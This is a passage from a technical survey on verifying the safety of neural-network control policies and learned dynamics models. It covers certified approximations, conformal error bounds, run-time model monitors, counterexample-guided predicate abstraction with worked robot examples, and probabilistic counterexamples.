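One can also replace the dynamics f with a small ReLU network N and allow an error of up to ε, instead of bounding each term of f. One must then prove that f(x) and N(x) differ by at most ε for every x in the region. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) show in *Neural Abstractions* that, if this bound holds, every real trajectory is also a trajectory of the approximate model. They train N on sampled points and use dReal to search the whole region for a point with a larger error. If dReal finds one, they add it to the training data and repeat. Like the modeller who stopped at 1.8, they start from samples, but they accept N only after proving the bound for every x.

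The proof takes most of the computing time. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up by dividing the region into boxes and bounding f in each box with a Taylor expansion. A network verifier then checks the resulting linear conditions. Because the expansion over-approximates f, this check can produce spurious counterexamples of its own. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore compute the true f at each counterexample. If the error there is within ε, the counterexample is spurious and they split the box. Using networks with three layers of 64 neurons, they certified all ten systems they tried in under 95 seconds each. dReal reached its one-hour limit on eight of them.

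*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a more general tool that also uses bounding and splitting, and runs on graphics processors. The tool accepts any nonlinear function written as a graph of elementary operations, so it could probably handle some simulators too.

Another experiment by Mathiesen and colleagues shows why a low average error is not enough. They trained a network to predict 50 steps of a simple system, and its mean squared error on the validation data was only 0.002. They certified an error of at most 0.1 on 99.03% of the region, but found two starting states near a corner with errors above 0.1. They note that training data often under-represents such corners.

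A certificate also covers only the dynamics that someone supplied. In a third experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on simulations of the Lorenz system, which is chaotic in a way that resembles weather. They then certified, in 89 hours, that a much smaller network stays within 0.6 of the large one. The proof does not establish how far the large network is from the Lorenz system.

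### Signs of an unsound refinement

Some mistakes are visible without a full proof. Any of these is a reason to distrust a new constraint:

- Some state has no successor. The real system always moves somewhere, so this proves that the model is wrong. In the faulty model, the old bound z ≥ x − 1 requires z ≥ 1 at x = 2, while the new one requires z ≤ 0.9. Every start above about 1.82 is stuck in this way.
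- A confirmed violation disappears. The run from 1.96 to 0.9604 is real, so every later model has to allow it.
- The constraint restates the property. "x1 stays below 0.95" is what the verifier is supposed to prove.
- Its limits are the largest and smallest values in a data set, and nobody can explain why the next value couldn't lie outside them.
- It forbids a transition that someone has recorded in the real system.

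A check for stuck states has to search for a state with no successor. Checking only whether the model has a run would miss stuck states, because starts such as x0 = 1 still have successors.

The test for forbidden transitions checks every logged pair of successive states against the new model. A single failure refutes the model, unless measurement error can explain it. If every pair passes, the value of the test depends on which states the pairs cover. In the worked example, x never exceeds 1 after the first step, so a log of a single million-step run contains at most one step that could show the bound z ≤ 0.45x to be wrong. A thousand short runs from different starting states would be a far better test.

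Constraints that link several steps, such as the constant wind c from the previous section, need whole logged runs.

### Learning the model from logs

If nobody can write down the dynamics, the obligation can't be proved from a formula. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, instead learn a model from the system's logs. They group the logged states using a few yes-or-no conditions and estimate the probability of each move between groups. The property limits the probability of ever reaching a bad state, for instance to 0.2. If the learned model exceeds this limit, the counterexample is a set of paths to bad states whose total probability in the model is above 0.2. It is spurious if the real system follows those paths with a total probability of 0.2 or less.

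Wang and colleagues check whether a counterexample is real by running the real system repeatedly and applying a sequential hypothesis test. The test compares a probability slightly above the limit with one slightly below it, such as 0.25 and 0.15. Each run that follows one of the counterexample's paths multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67. Each run that doesn't multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88. With error rates of 5%, the test accepts the counterexample as real when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it as spurious when the ratio falls to 1/19. The test therefore rejects the counterexample if none of the first 24 runs follows one of its paths.

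Here, a "spurious" counterexample is one whose paths are too rare to break the limit, though they may still be possible. The test for this has a bounded chance of error. When it rejects a counterexample, the program looks for the move whose probability the model overestimates most and trains a classifier to split the group where that move starts.

A "verified" result has a weaker guarantee. Wang and colleagues report that the property holds if the learned model is correct, and they supply the model so that others can examine it. They prove that the result carries over to the real system only if the number of logged runs is unlimited. A model learned from a finite log may lack a rare but dangerous move, and if that model satisfies the limit, the program stops without looking for the missing move.

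In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu use a learned model to keep a policy safe during training. Their program, VELM, fits a formula to the recorded transitions and adds an error margin ε, equal to the formula's largest error on that data. It then trains a simple controller to imitate the neural policy and computes a set of states in which this controller is provably safe according to the model. If the neural policy picks an action that might lead out of this set, the simple controller takes over. If the real system moves to a state outside the predicted range, VELM learns a new model.

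Wang and Zhu prove that exploration is safe if the predicted range always contains the real next state. If the range misses that state with probability below δM at each step, the state after t steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δM)^t. This bound is about 82% for δM = 0.001 and t = 200. They assume that δM is small when there is enough data, but don't calculate it.

A model's error on new inputs can exceed the largest error seen so far. Suppose the learned model of x²/4 is the line 0.7x − 0.45, which meets the curve at x = 1 and x = 1.8. Its largest error between those points is 0.04. With that as the error bound, the model predicts a value between 0.91 and 0.99 at x = 2, but the real value is 1.

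Across ten benchmarks, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that also uses a learned model to override unsafe actions. The first policy in each training run had no protection because there was no model yet.

### Recent bounds on the error of learned models

Several newer methods use *conformal prediction*, which derives a probabilistic bound on the next error from past errors. The modeller holds some transitions out of training and sorts the model's errors on them. With 99 such transitions, there is at least a 95% probability that the next error is no larger than the 95th smallest, provided that the next transition comes from the same distribution.

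*Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026) enlarges a learned model's reachable sets in this way, so that they contain the true trajectory with a probability that the user chooses. Its tests include a simulated swimmer with 28 state variables. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) calculates error intervals for every time step and trains policies to extend the period for which safety can be guaranteed.

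The guarantee is statistical, so it doesn't justify an unconditional "safe". About 5% of the starts in [1, 2] lead to x1 ≥ 0.95, and a model that covers 90% of real transitions could leave out all of these cases. Such a model would only support the conclusion that x1 stays below 0.95 with a probability of at least 90%.

The assumption about the distribution is also easy to break. Engineers often collect data before they design the controller, and a new controller takes the system to different states. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) reduces the dependence on the controller by calibrating the model's prediction errors instead of the final reachable sets. The controller can then affect the calibrated errors only where the model is inaccurate. The refinement loop can also break the assumption. If a modeller tries several constraints and keeps the one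 that best fits the set-aside data, those data no longer provide an independent test, and the final model needs fresh ones.

*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the error without statistics, using the errors at known data points and a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast a function can change. For the line 0.7x − 0.45, the error changes by at most 0.3 per unit of x on [1, 2]. The error is 0 at x = 1.8, so at x = 2 it can't exceed 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The true error there is 0.05. The method bounds the error at every x in the interval, but it relies on the 0.3 limit being correct even where there is no data. In one of the paper's experiments, the Lipschitz constant comes from differentiating the equations of the simulated system, which isn't possible if the equations are unknown.

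Other work certifies the learned model but assumes its accuracy. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compute reachable sets fast enough to plan a robot's movements while it operates. They account for sensor errors, model errors and disturbances with a box around each plan's starting state. The sets are sound for the learned model, but the user has to make sure the box is large enough for the real robot.

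### Monitoring the assumption at run time

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer begin with several candidate models, each with a controller and a machine-checked proof that the controller is safe in that model. They create more candidates by *verification-preserving model updates*, which change the equations, the controller and the proof together. For example, one update adds a disturbance to the dynamics, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

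Each candidate model has two monitors. The controller monitor checks whether the candidate's proven controller could take a given action, and the model monitor checks whether the latest observed transition is possible in that candidate. The learning system may take only actions that every remaining candidate allows. When an observation contradicts a candidate, the system drops that candidate, which leaves more actions to choose from.

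Dropping a candidate refines the model using data, and here it can be sound. Take x' = x + c again, where c is constant and the candidates for it are −1, 0 and 1. One step from 0 to 1 rules out −1 and 0. But if c can change, a candidate that was wrong earlier may become right, so the system has to bring the dropped candidates back. Fulton and Platzer do this when their simulated car moves between tasks, such as from an intersection to a pedestrian crossing.

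They prove that the system stays safe if one of the original candidates is accurate, an assumption that monitoring can refute but never confirm. In a cruise-control simulation in which an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration, their method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes, and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method. They translated the monitors into Python by hand for these tests, so the proofs don't cover the exact code that ran.

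If none of the candidates is accurate, the system may eventually drop them all. The published algorithm permits an action when every remaining candidate allows it, so with no candidates left it would permit every action. A deployed version should instead switch to a fallback, such as braking.

A monitor also detects a broken assumption only after the transition has happened. A monitor for z ≤ 0.45x would raise an alarm when the system moves from 2 to 1, but by then x1 ≥ 0.95 already holds. Monitoring can prevent a failure only if some time passes between the first broken assumption and the unsafe state, and a safe action is available in that time.

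## Splitting abstract states automatically

In the last two sections, each tighter constraint needed its own argument that it keeps every real transition. We don't need a separate argument for each change if we know the environment's rules exactly and the model is loose only because it treats many concrete states as one abstract state. A program can then tighten the model by splitting abstract states, and no split can remove real behaviour.

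*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) describes a CEGAR loop of this kind for neural policies. The loop automates *policy predicate abstraction*, which *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced with splits chosen by hand.

The method applies to planning problems with finitely many states. A state is a list of whole-number variables with limited ranges. The network scores every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. An action changes the variables by linear formulas. It may have several possible outcomes, for instance because moving a block can fail, and the verifier considers all of them.

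### Predicates and the transition test

A *predicate* is a condition, such as x < y, that is true or false in each concrete state. Two concrete states belong to the same abstract state if every predicate in the current set P has the same truth value in both. A set of n predicates gives at most 2^n abstract states, many of which are usually empty.

In this example, a robot has x units of charge and needs y units to get back to its dock, where x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 5. It has two actions. "Work" requires at least one unit of charge and uses one, and "wait" changes nothing. The network scores "work" at ReLU(x) and "wait" at 2.5, so the policy chooses "work" whenever x is at least 3, regardless of y. A state is unsafe if x < y. Runs start with x = 3 and y = 0, 1 or 2. The policy is safe from these states because the robot works once and then waits with 2 units left.

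The model lets an action lead from abstract state A to abstract state A' if some concrete state s meets four conditions:

- s belongs to A.
- The action is possible in s.
- The resulting state belongs to A'.
- The policy chooses this action in s.

Such a state is a *witness* for the abstract transition. Suppose that x < y is the only predicate so far. The solver checks whether working can lead from x ≥ y to x < y by searching for whole numbers with x ≥ y, x ≥ 1, x − 1 < y and x > 2.5. It returns SAT, with (3, 3) as one witness.

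The test covers a single decision, so it contains only one copy of the network, unlike a multi-step query. Vinzent and colleagues see this as the main advantage of their method, but the method has to run a great many tests.

Each test is still hard, and with only the general-purpose solver Z3, Vinzent and colleagues could rarely build the abstract model. They had more success with Marabou, a solver made for neural networks. Marabou treats the integer variables as real numbers, so if it returns x = 2.7, the program runs the test again with x ≤ 2 and with x ≥ 3, and continues until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

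### Why a new predicate cannot hide a failure

If the concrete system can move from s to s', then s is itself a witness for the transition between their two abstract states. This holds for any set of predicates, so every real run has a counterpart in every version of the model. Write T(P) for the pairs (s, s') whose abstract states the model connects. If P' contains all of P and possibly more, then

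T ⊆ T(P') ⊆ T(P).

A hand-made refinement can violate these two inclusions. With automatic splitting, a badly chosen predicate wastes time but can't make a "safe" verdict wrong.

Running time is a serious constraint, though. Vinzent and colleagues tried hand-made sets of predicates of increasing size and found that medium-sized ones were usually fastest. Small sets make every test slow because each abstract state covers a wide range of network inputs, while large sets produce a huge number of abstract states. A loop that starts with no predicates has slow tests at first, so it wasn't obvious that choosing predicates automatically would work at all.

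### Two causes of a spurious path

Suppose the model contains a path to an unsafe state, and a concrete run has followed it as far as some state s. The next abstract transition exists because of a witness w, which may be a different state from s. The run can then break off at s for either of these reasons:

- **Transition-caused:** the environment can't make the required step from s, whatever the policy does.
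- **Policy-caused:** the environment could make the step, but the policy chooses another action in s.

Ordinary predicate abstraction has only transition-caused failures, and standard methods exist for them. A policy-caused failure calls for a predicate that separates the states where the network chooses the action from those where it doesn't. Vinzent and Hoffmann approximate this boundary with comparisons between one variable and one number, such as x < 3. In *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, an earlier version of the work, they explain that they avoid the obvious predicate, "the policy chooses this action", because every such predicate would put another copy of the network into the transition tests.

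### The refinement algorithm

The loop starts with no predicates and explores the abstract states that the policy can reach. If none of them contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe. Otherwise the loop passes on the abstract start state and the sequence of actions that led to the unsafe one, with a particular outcome for each action. It drops the abstract states in between, because several abstract paths may share the same actions and one refinement can deal with them together. The refinement then works as follows:

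1. **Check the prefixes without the policy.** The solver looks for a permitted start from which the environment allows the first action, then the first two, and so on. Finally it checks whether the whole sequence can end in an unsafe state. These queries contain no network, so they are cheap.
2. **If a prefix fails, track the condition that failed.** The program adds this condition as a predicate, along with its weakest preconditions, and returns to the main loop.
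3. **If the whole sequence is possible, test one run.** The solver supplies a concrete run, and the program evaluates the policy on each of its states. If the policy chooses the right action every time, the violation is real and the loop stops.
4. **Otherwise, split at the first disagreement.** The program takes the first state s in which the policy chooses differently, and adds predicates that set s apart, again with their weakest preconditions.

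The *weakest precondition* of a condition is what must hold before an action for the condition to hold afterwards. For linear updates, substitution gives the weakest precondition. For example, working replaces x with x − 1, so x < y holds afterwards exactly if x − 1 < y held before, which for whole numbers means x ≤ y. Repeating the substitution for each earlier action gives a chain of predicates back to the start of the sequence. The abstract start state then determines whether the condition holds at the end.

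This may not remove the spurious path at once. The path may remain but fail at an earlier step, which a later round then deals with. Vinzent and Hoffmann tried removing the whole spurious prefix in one round by also tracking the conditions under which each earlier action is possible. In preliminary tests this added too many irrelevant predicates and made the program much slower.

Two methods can perform the split in the last step. *Witness splitting* compares s with the witness w, variable by variable. It adds v < w(v) if a variable v is smaller in s than in w, and v > w(v) if it is larger. *Concretization exclusion* separates s from all other states, without using the witness, by adding v ≤ s(v) − 1 and v ≥ s(v) + 1 for every variable v.

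With witness splitting, the robot example takes four rounds:

| Round | Actions on the abstract path | What the check finds | New predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, since all states are still together | No permitted start is unsafe | x < y |
| 2 | Work | Transition-caused: x falls to 2, and y is at most 2 | x ≤ y |
| 3 | Work, work | Policy-caused: the environment allows (3, 2), (2, 2), (1, 2), but the policy waits at (2, 2) | x < 3, y < 3, x < 4 |
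| 4 | No unsafe path | The policy is safe | |

Suppose the witness for the second "work" in round 3 is (3, 3), where the policy does choose to work. Both variables are smaller in (2, 2), so the program adds x < 3 and y < 3. Before the first "work", these conditions become x < 4 and y < 3. In round 4, every abstract state that the robot can enter by working satisfies x < 3. The policy waits in all of these states, so the model cannot reach x < y.

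Concretization exclusion would also finish in round 4 but need five new predicates instead of three, because it also cuts off x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1.

The solver's choice of witness also matters. If it had returned (5, 5), the new predicates would have been x < 5 and y < 5. The states (3, 3) and (4, 4) would have stayed in the same abstract state as (2, 2), the same path would have reappeared, and the loop would have needed at least one more round.

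### Why testing one run per round is enough

Step 3 replays only one run, so it can miss a real violation by another run with the same actions. Suppose the robot can start at (2, 2) or (3, 3) instead. Working once from either state leads to x < y, so the solver may return the run from (2, 2). The policy waits at (2, 2), so the program treats the path as policy-caused and refines. But the policy chooses to work at (3, 3), so the run from there is a real violation.

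An exact check would avoid this mistake, but it needs n copies of the network for a path of n actions. The mistake is also temporary. If the refinement separates the two starts, the abstract state with (3, 3) still has an unsafe path, and (3, 3) is the only permitted start left in it, so the next test finds the violation. A missed violation always stays in the model, unlike in Bak and Tran's rounded search.

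Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop is *complete*, meaning that after finitely many rounds it either finds a real violation or proves the policy safe. As in the loop of Clarke and colleagues, every refinement separates at least two concrete states that shared an abstract state. The robot has 36 states, so the loop needs at most 35 refinements. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) uses the same argument for environments with probabilities, which the next section covers.

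The bound has no practical value for larger problems. A sliding puzzle with eight tiles has 9! = 362,880 arrangements, before counting the model's other variables.

The earlier example, x' = x²/4 + ReLU(1 − x), has infinitely many states, so no such bound applies, but a short proof exists. If the solver can handle the square exactly, the predicate x ≤ 1 is enough to prove that x2 can't reach 1.5, because no state between 0 and 2 has a successor above 1. However, an automatic loop might never find this predicate.

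### Results on 27 policies

The test policies control variants of three planning problems. In Blocksworld, the policy moves 4, 6 or 8 blocks, and a state is unsafe if too many of them are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides tiles on a three-by-three grid and must avoid certain positions. In Transport, a truck takes packages across a bridge and must not be too heavily loaded on the way. Moves in the first two problems can fail, which raises a cost, and only some of the policies take these costs into account. Every network has two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Vinzent and colleagues allowed 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory per run. Witness splitting gave these results:

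| Problem | Policies | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Predicates at the end | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 19–29 | 9–11 | 9 s to 7 h |
| 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 34–42 | 17–23 | 4 min to 1.6 h |
| 8 blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 63–64 | 13–32 | 3 min to 8.1 h |
| 8-puzzle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50–128 | 26–72 | 5 min to 11.7 h |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12–39 | 3–22 | 1 s to 1 min |

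The last three columns cover only the policies that the loop decided. It proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. It decided all nine policies with 16 neurons per layer, but only six of those with 32 and five of those with 64. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the method's scope is limited even though each test contains only one copy of the network.

The final abstraction is sometimes almost as detailed as the concrete system. Vinzent and Hoffmann compare the final number of predicates with the number needed to distinguish every value of every variable. The proofs for 4 blocks used 10 to 16% of that number, those for 6 blocks used 28 to 35%, and the two safety proofs for the 8-puzzle used 90 and 93%. The 8-puzzle models remain manageable mostly because the policy reaches only a small part of them.

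Most refinements in the safety proofs repaired the environment side. Across the 14 runs, 81 of 329 rounds, about a quarter, dealt with a failure caused by the policy. This is plausible for a loop that starts from nothing, since it first has to learn basic facts about how actions change the state. In the six unsafe runs, policy-caused failures accounted for 66 of 98 rounds, or about two thirds.

One Transport policy accounts for 20 of those 66. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the loop kept testing the wrong start state, as in the example with (2, 2) and (3, 3). The violation there is one action long, so checking that path exactly would have needed only one copy of the network. Using the exact check for short paths and the single test for longer ones would probably have saved many of those rounds, but they didn't try this.

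### Heuristic search and the choice of splitting method

Each round needs only one unsafe path to refine the model, so the loop doesn't have to build the whole abstract state space every time. Vinzent and colleagues first explore the abstract states that look closest to an unsafe one, measured by how many predicates differ in value from what the unsafety condition implies.

Without this rule, the loop decided 7 fewer policies, and one violation with 8 blocks took about 8 hours to find instead of 3 minutes. The rule had no effect in Transport, where a single flag marks the unsafe states, so the count doesn't distinguish states near the unsafe ones from states far away.

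The program also reuses earlier results. If no transition connects two abstract states, none connects the smaller states inside them either, so the program can skip those tests. The gain from this reuse was usually modest.

Witness splitting decided 20 policies and concretization exclusion decided 17, but concretization exclusion was faster on 11 policies, most of them easier ones. It adds many predicates at once, which quickly makes the model fine enough on small problems but overwhelms the search on large ones.

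### Comparison with nuXmv

Vinzent and colleagues also translated each policy into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran six of its methods. Five of these can in principle prove safety, but none proved any policy safe. Two of the methods, including nuXmv's own explicit predicate abstraction, never finished.

For unsafe policies the picture is mixed:

| Unsafe policy, neurons per layer | Length of violation | Witness splitting | Concretization exclusion | Fastest nuXmv method |
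|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, ignores costs, 16 | 2 | 281 s | 222 s | 17 s |
| 8 blocks, considers costs, 16 | 2 | 169 s | 10 s | 8 s |
| 8-puzzle, considers costs, 16 | 4 | 8,039 s | 7,383 s | 811 s |
| Transport, 16 | 1 | 1.3 s | 335 s | 246 s |
| Transport, 32 | 1 | 64 s | 361 s | 1,500 s |
| Transport, 64 | 1 | 1.4 s | 609 s | 16 s |

In the first three cases, nuXmv was 10 to 22 times faster than witness splitting. In Transport, Vinzent and colleagues report that their method was faster by two orders of magnitude, but compared with the fastest nuXmv method for each policy, it was about 190, 24 and 11 times faster. With concretization exclusion, their method was no longer faster for two of the three policies.

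All six violations are one to four actions long, which suits methods that search short runs first. It therefore makes sense to run a multi-step query for a few steps before the loop or alongside it. Random simulation might also have found some of these violations, but the comparison doesn't include it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the abstraction, because nuXmv treats a network as a long list of ordinary constraints, while the loop uses a solver built for networks. Vinzent and Hoffmann also tried multi-step queries with a form of k-induction in their own software, but this didn't prove anything safe either. They attribute this to a lack of network-specific techniques for queries with several copies of a policy that chooses between actions. Neither paper tests k-induction with a network-specific solver, the method whiRL 2.0 used for its proofs.

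### Policies that are safe because they get stuck

In these experiments, a run ends if the policy chooses an action that is impossible in the current state, such as moving a tile off the grid. A run that has ended can't reach an unsafe state, so a policy can count as safe because it gets stuck.

Developers often add a filter that takes the best-scoring of the possible actions. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) checked the same 27 policies with such a filter. Two 8-puzzle policies that the 2023 loop had proved safe, with 32 and 64 neurons per layer, were unsafe with the filter. Of the other 12 policies with safety proofs, 8 were also safe with the filter, and the program couldn't decide the remaining 4 within its limits.

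The earlier proofs are correct for the concrete system without the filter. The filter changes a run only when the policy's first choice isn't possible, by adding a transition where the run would have ended. Because the unfiltered model lacks these transitions, proving it safe doesn't prove the filtered system safe. An "unsafe" verdict does carry over, because every unfiltered run is also a filtered one.

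The filter makes the transition tests harder. Without it, the chosen action must score higher than every other action, but the filter changes each comparison to "this action scores higher, or the other one is impossible". Vinzent and Hoffmann could decide only 7 of the 27 policies with a direct encoding of these conditions. After simplifying the encoding, they could decide 18, with speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude.

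### Choosing predicates from the decision boundary

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable in which the two states differ, even if the variable has no influence on the policy. In the robot example, the predicate y < 3 is unnecessary. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues) tries to leave out such predicates by using the solver to find which variables influence the policy.

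The program starts from the witness and lets some of its variables move part of the way towards the state s, while the others stay fixed. If the policy's choice can't change, the moving variables are irrelevant at that distance. The program adds variables to this group one at a time, beginning with those that seem to affect the network's scores least. The variables it can't add are *relevant*. A binary search then finds the smallest distance at which at least one variable is relevant, and the program splits only on the relevant variables.

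For the witness (3, 3) and the state (2, 2), changing y from 3 to 2 has no effect, but changing x from 3 to 2 makes the policy wait. The program would add only x < 3 and its precondition x < 4, which are enough to prove the robot safe.

They also varied where to split: at the witness's value (as before), halfway to s, or at the distance the binary search found. Splitting halfway looks attractive when the witness is far from the boundary, like (5, 5) in the robot example.

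The evaluation compared seven configurations on 18 of the Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies, with ten random seeds each. At least one run finished for 16 of the policies. The new selection of variables gave the best average time on 7 of these, the old method of using all variables on 5, splitting only on the variable with the largest effect on the scores on 3, and choosing variables and split points at random on 1. On 9 of the 16 policies, all seven configurations, including the random one, had average times of the same order of magnitude.

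The selection reduces the number of predicates added by policy-caused refinements, as intended, but other refinements mostly cancel the benefit. For one policy with 6 blocks, policy-caused refinements added 10 predicates on average instead of 18. However, the loop added more predicates for transition-caused failures, so it still ended with 38 predicates and needed 30 rounds instead of 21. Splitting at the witness's value, the original choice, worked best overall.

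These experiments also suggest reading the 2023 times with caution. For every configuration, the standard deviation of the running time was of the same order as the average on at least half of the 16 policies, probably because the time depends heavily on which witness the solver returns. For one policy with 8 blocks that had been undecided in 2023, the loop proved safety with some seeds and timed out with others. A user with several processors could therefore run the loop with different seeds in parallel and stop when any run finishes, since every finished run gives a correct verdict. Vinzent and colleagues similarly propose a portfolio of different splitting strategies.

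### Policies written as rules

Policy-caused failures also occur in policies that are not neural networks. *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2018) describes the same two causes for policies written in answer set programming (ASP). In ASP, the programmer states logical rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them.

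In Saribatur and Eiter's example, a robot searches a grid with unknown obstacles for a missing person. Unless it sees the person, its policy sends it towards the farthest point it can reach. The task is to check that it always finds the person. An n-by-n grid gives more than 2^(n·n) states, and a direct search for a failing run exceeded its time or memory limit on larger grids, such as n = 64. Saribatur and Eiter group the cells into four quadrants. If a rule depends on information lost in this grouping, they make its conclusion optional, so that the simplified program still allows everything the original does.

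The simplified program then produces a run in which the robot goes to the north-east quadrant and stays there without finding anyone. This run is spurious because the real policy would send the robot from the north-east back to the north-west. Saribatur and Eiter eliminate the run by restoring some information about which quadrant contains the farthest point and whether that point is at least half a grid away.

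They refine by hand, using hints from the rules that the spurious run violates, and leave a systematic procedure to later work. A person can do this because the policy's rules explicitly mention the farthest point. A neural network contains no such rule, so Vinzent and colleagues must estimate the network's decision boundary from pairs of states on either side.

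## Counterexamples in probabilistic environments

The loop in the last section considers every possible random outcome, however unlikely. If a block has a 1% chance of slipping, the verifier includes runs in which it slips whenever that does harm, so a policy counts as unsafe if it has any chance of failing. This is often too strict, and a limit on the probability of failure would be more useful.

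In a probabilistic environment, some behaviour is random with known probabilities, and the rest is unknown. An *adversary* is a rule that fixes the unknown part by choosing which option the environment takes in each state. Together, an adversary and a start state determine the policy's probability of failure. If this probability exceeds the allowed limit for some adversary and some permitted start state, the policy violates the limit, and that pair is the counterexample.

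A counterexample to "the probability of failure is at most p" is usually a set of paths from the same start state, because a single failing path is rarely probable enough to exceed p. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009) prove in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* that a finite set is always enough, but it can be very large. For example, if a system fails with probability 0.01 at each step, the n shortest failing paths have a total probability of 1 − 0.99^n, so it takes 69 paths to exceed 0.5 and 299 to exceed 0.95.

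### Real paths that do not add up

Suppose a delivery robot starts in a hall with either a tall load or a wide one. Traffic sends it into the left corridor with probability 0.3 and into the right corridor with probability 0.3. Otherwise it stays in the hall, where it cannot collide with anything. A tall load hits a beam in the left corridor, and a wide load hits the door frame in the right one. The probability of a collision must not exceed 0.5.

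Suppose the model tracks the robot's position but not its load. The abstract state "left corridor" then contains robots with tall loads, which collide, and robots with wide loads, which don't. The adversary can choose the collision in both the left and right corridors, so the model's failure probability is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which exceeds the limit.

Both paths are real, but one requires a tall load and the other a wide one. From either start, the concrete system fails with probability 0.3, so the counterexample is spurious. Replaying the two paths separately would not reveal this, because each replay would end in a collision. The model omits a quantity that stays constant during a run, like the wind c in the earlier example. Omitting the wind produced an impossible run, but here every run is possible and the only error is in the sum of their probabilities.

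*Probabilistic CEGAR*, by Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, describes this problem for systems without neural networks. For each failing path, the paper's method computes the condition that a start state must satisfy for the path to be possible, and weights that condition by the path's probability. A MaxSMT solver then looks for the start state that satisfies conditions with the greatest total weight. For the robot, "the load is tall" and "the load is wide" each have weight 0.3, and no start state satisfies both, so the greatest total weight is 0.3.

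### Adding a neural policy

In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues combined this method with their loop for neural policies. A counterexample can now be spurious for four reasons:

| Cause | Example with the robot | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The environment can't produce one of the paths | The beam is too high for any load to hit | Track the condition that failed |
| The environment allows the path, but the policy never takes it | Loads hit the beam only at full speed, and the policy always slows down there | Witness splitting |
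| The environment allows each path, but not enough of them from one start | Tall loads hit only the beam, and wide loads only the door frame | Start splitting |
| The environment allows enough paths from one start, but the policy doesn't take them all from there | At full speed any load hits either obstacle, but the policy speeds on the left only with tall loads and on the right only with wide ones | Start splitting |

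The first two repairs are those of the last section. The loop begins with a single predicate, which separates unsafe states from the others, and then repeats these steps:

1. Find the adversary and start state with the highest failure probability in the model. If this probability is within the limit, the policy is safe.
2. Otherwise, collect that adversary's failing paths, starting with the most probable. If the environment can't produce one of them, refine the model and start again.
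3. When the total exceeds the limit, use MaxSMT to find the most probable subset of paths that the environment allows from a single start. If its probability is within the limit, either collect more paths or refine.
4. Check whether the policy can take each path in this subset. If it can't take one of them, refine.
5. Check whether the policy can take all the paths in the subset from one start. If so, the policy is unsafe. If not, refine.

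As in the earlier loop, the cheaper checks without the network (steps 2 and 3) come first.

The choice in step 3 depends on how much failure probability the program has not yet examined. In the robot's case, the two paths account for the model's entire failure probability of 0.6, so the true value can't exceed 0.3 and the program refines. If the model contained further failing paths with a total probability of 0.25, the sum could reach 0.55, and the program would have to collect some of them before deciding. To guarantee that the collecting ends, the program also refines once the collected paths have enough total probability but it has reached paths less probable than 0.00001.

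*Start splitting* separates the start states that belong to different paths. After a failure in step 3, the program takes the best start it found and one start for each path left out. After a failure in step 5, it takes one start for each path in the subset. For each variable v, it then adds a predicate v ≤ c for every value c that v has in these starts, except the largest. If the values are 2, 5 and 9, the new predicates are v ≤ 2 and v ≤ 5. If the robot's load is a variable that is 0 for tall and 1 for wide, the only new predicate is load ≤ 0. The load never changes, so the refined model also distinguishes the two kinds of robot in the corridors, and its failure probability falls to 0.3.

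### An incomplete check that does no harm

Step 5 can reject a real counterexample. Suppose the environment allows three failing paths from one start, each with probability 0.3, and the limit is again 0.5. The policy can take each path from some start, but it cannot take all three from the same start, so the check fails. It may still take two of them from the same start, and their total probability of 0.6 exceeds the limit.

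An exact check would have to search for the best subset under the policy, which is a MaxSMT problem containing a neural network. Few solvers support such problems, so Vinzent and colleagues test only the subset from step 3 and refine if the test fails.

This can add rounds, but it can't produce a wrong verdict. The program returns "unsafe" only after finding a common start for enough real paths. It returns "safe" only if the model's failure probability, which is never lower than the true one, is within the limit. The loop always ends, by the same argument as in the version without probabilities. The cutoff for improbable paths is harmless for the same reasons.

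### Narrowing the failure probability from both sides

Often nobody knows in advance which limit the policy can meet. The same loop can estimate the failure probability for the worst start and adversary. The highest failure probability in the current model is an upper bound on this value, and the largest total that has passed step 5 is a lower bound.
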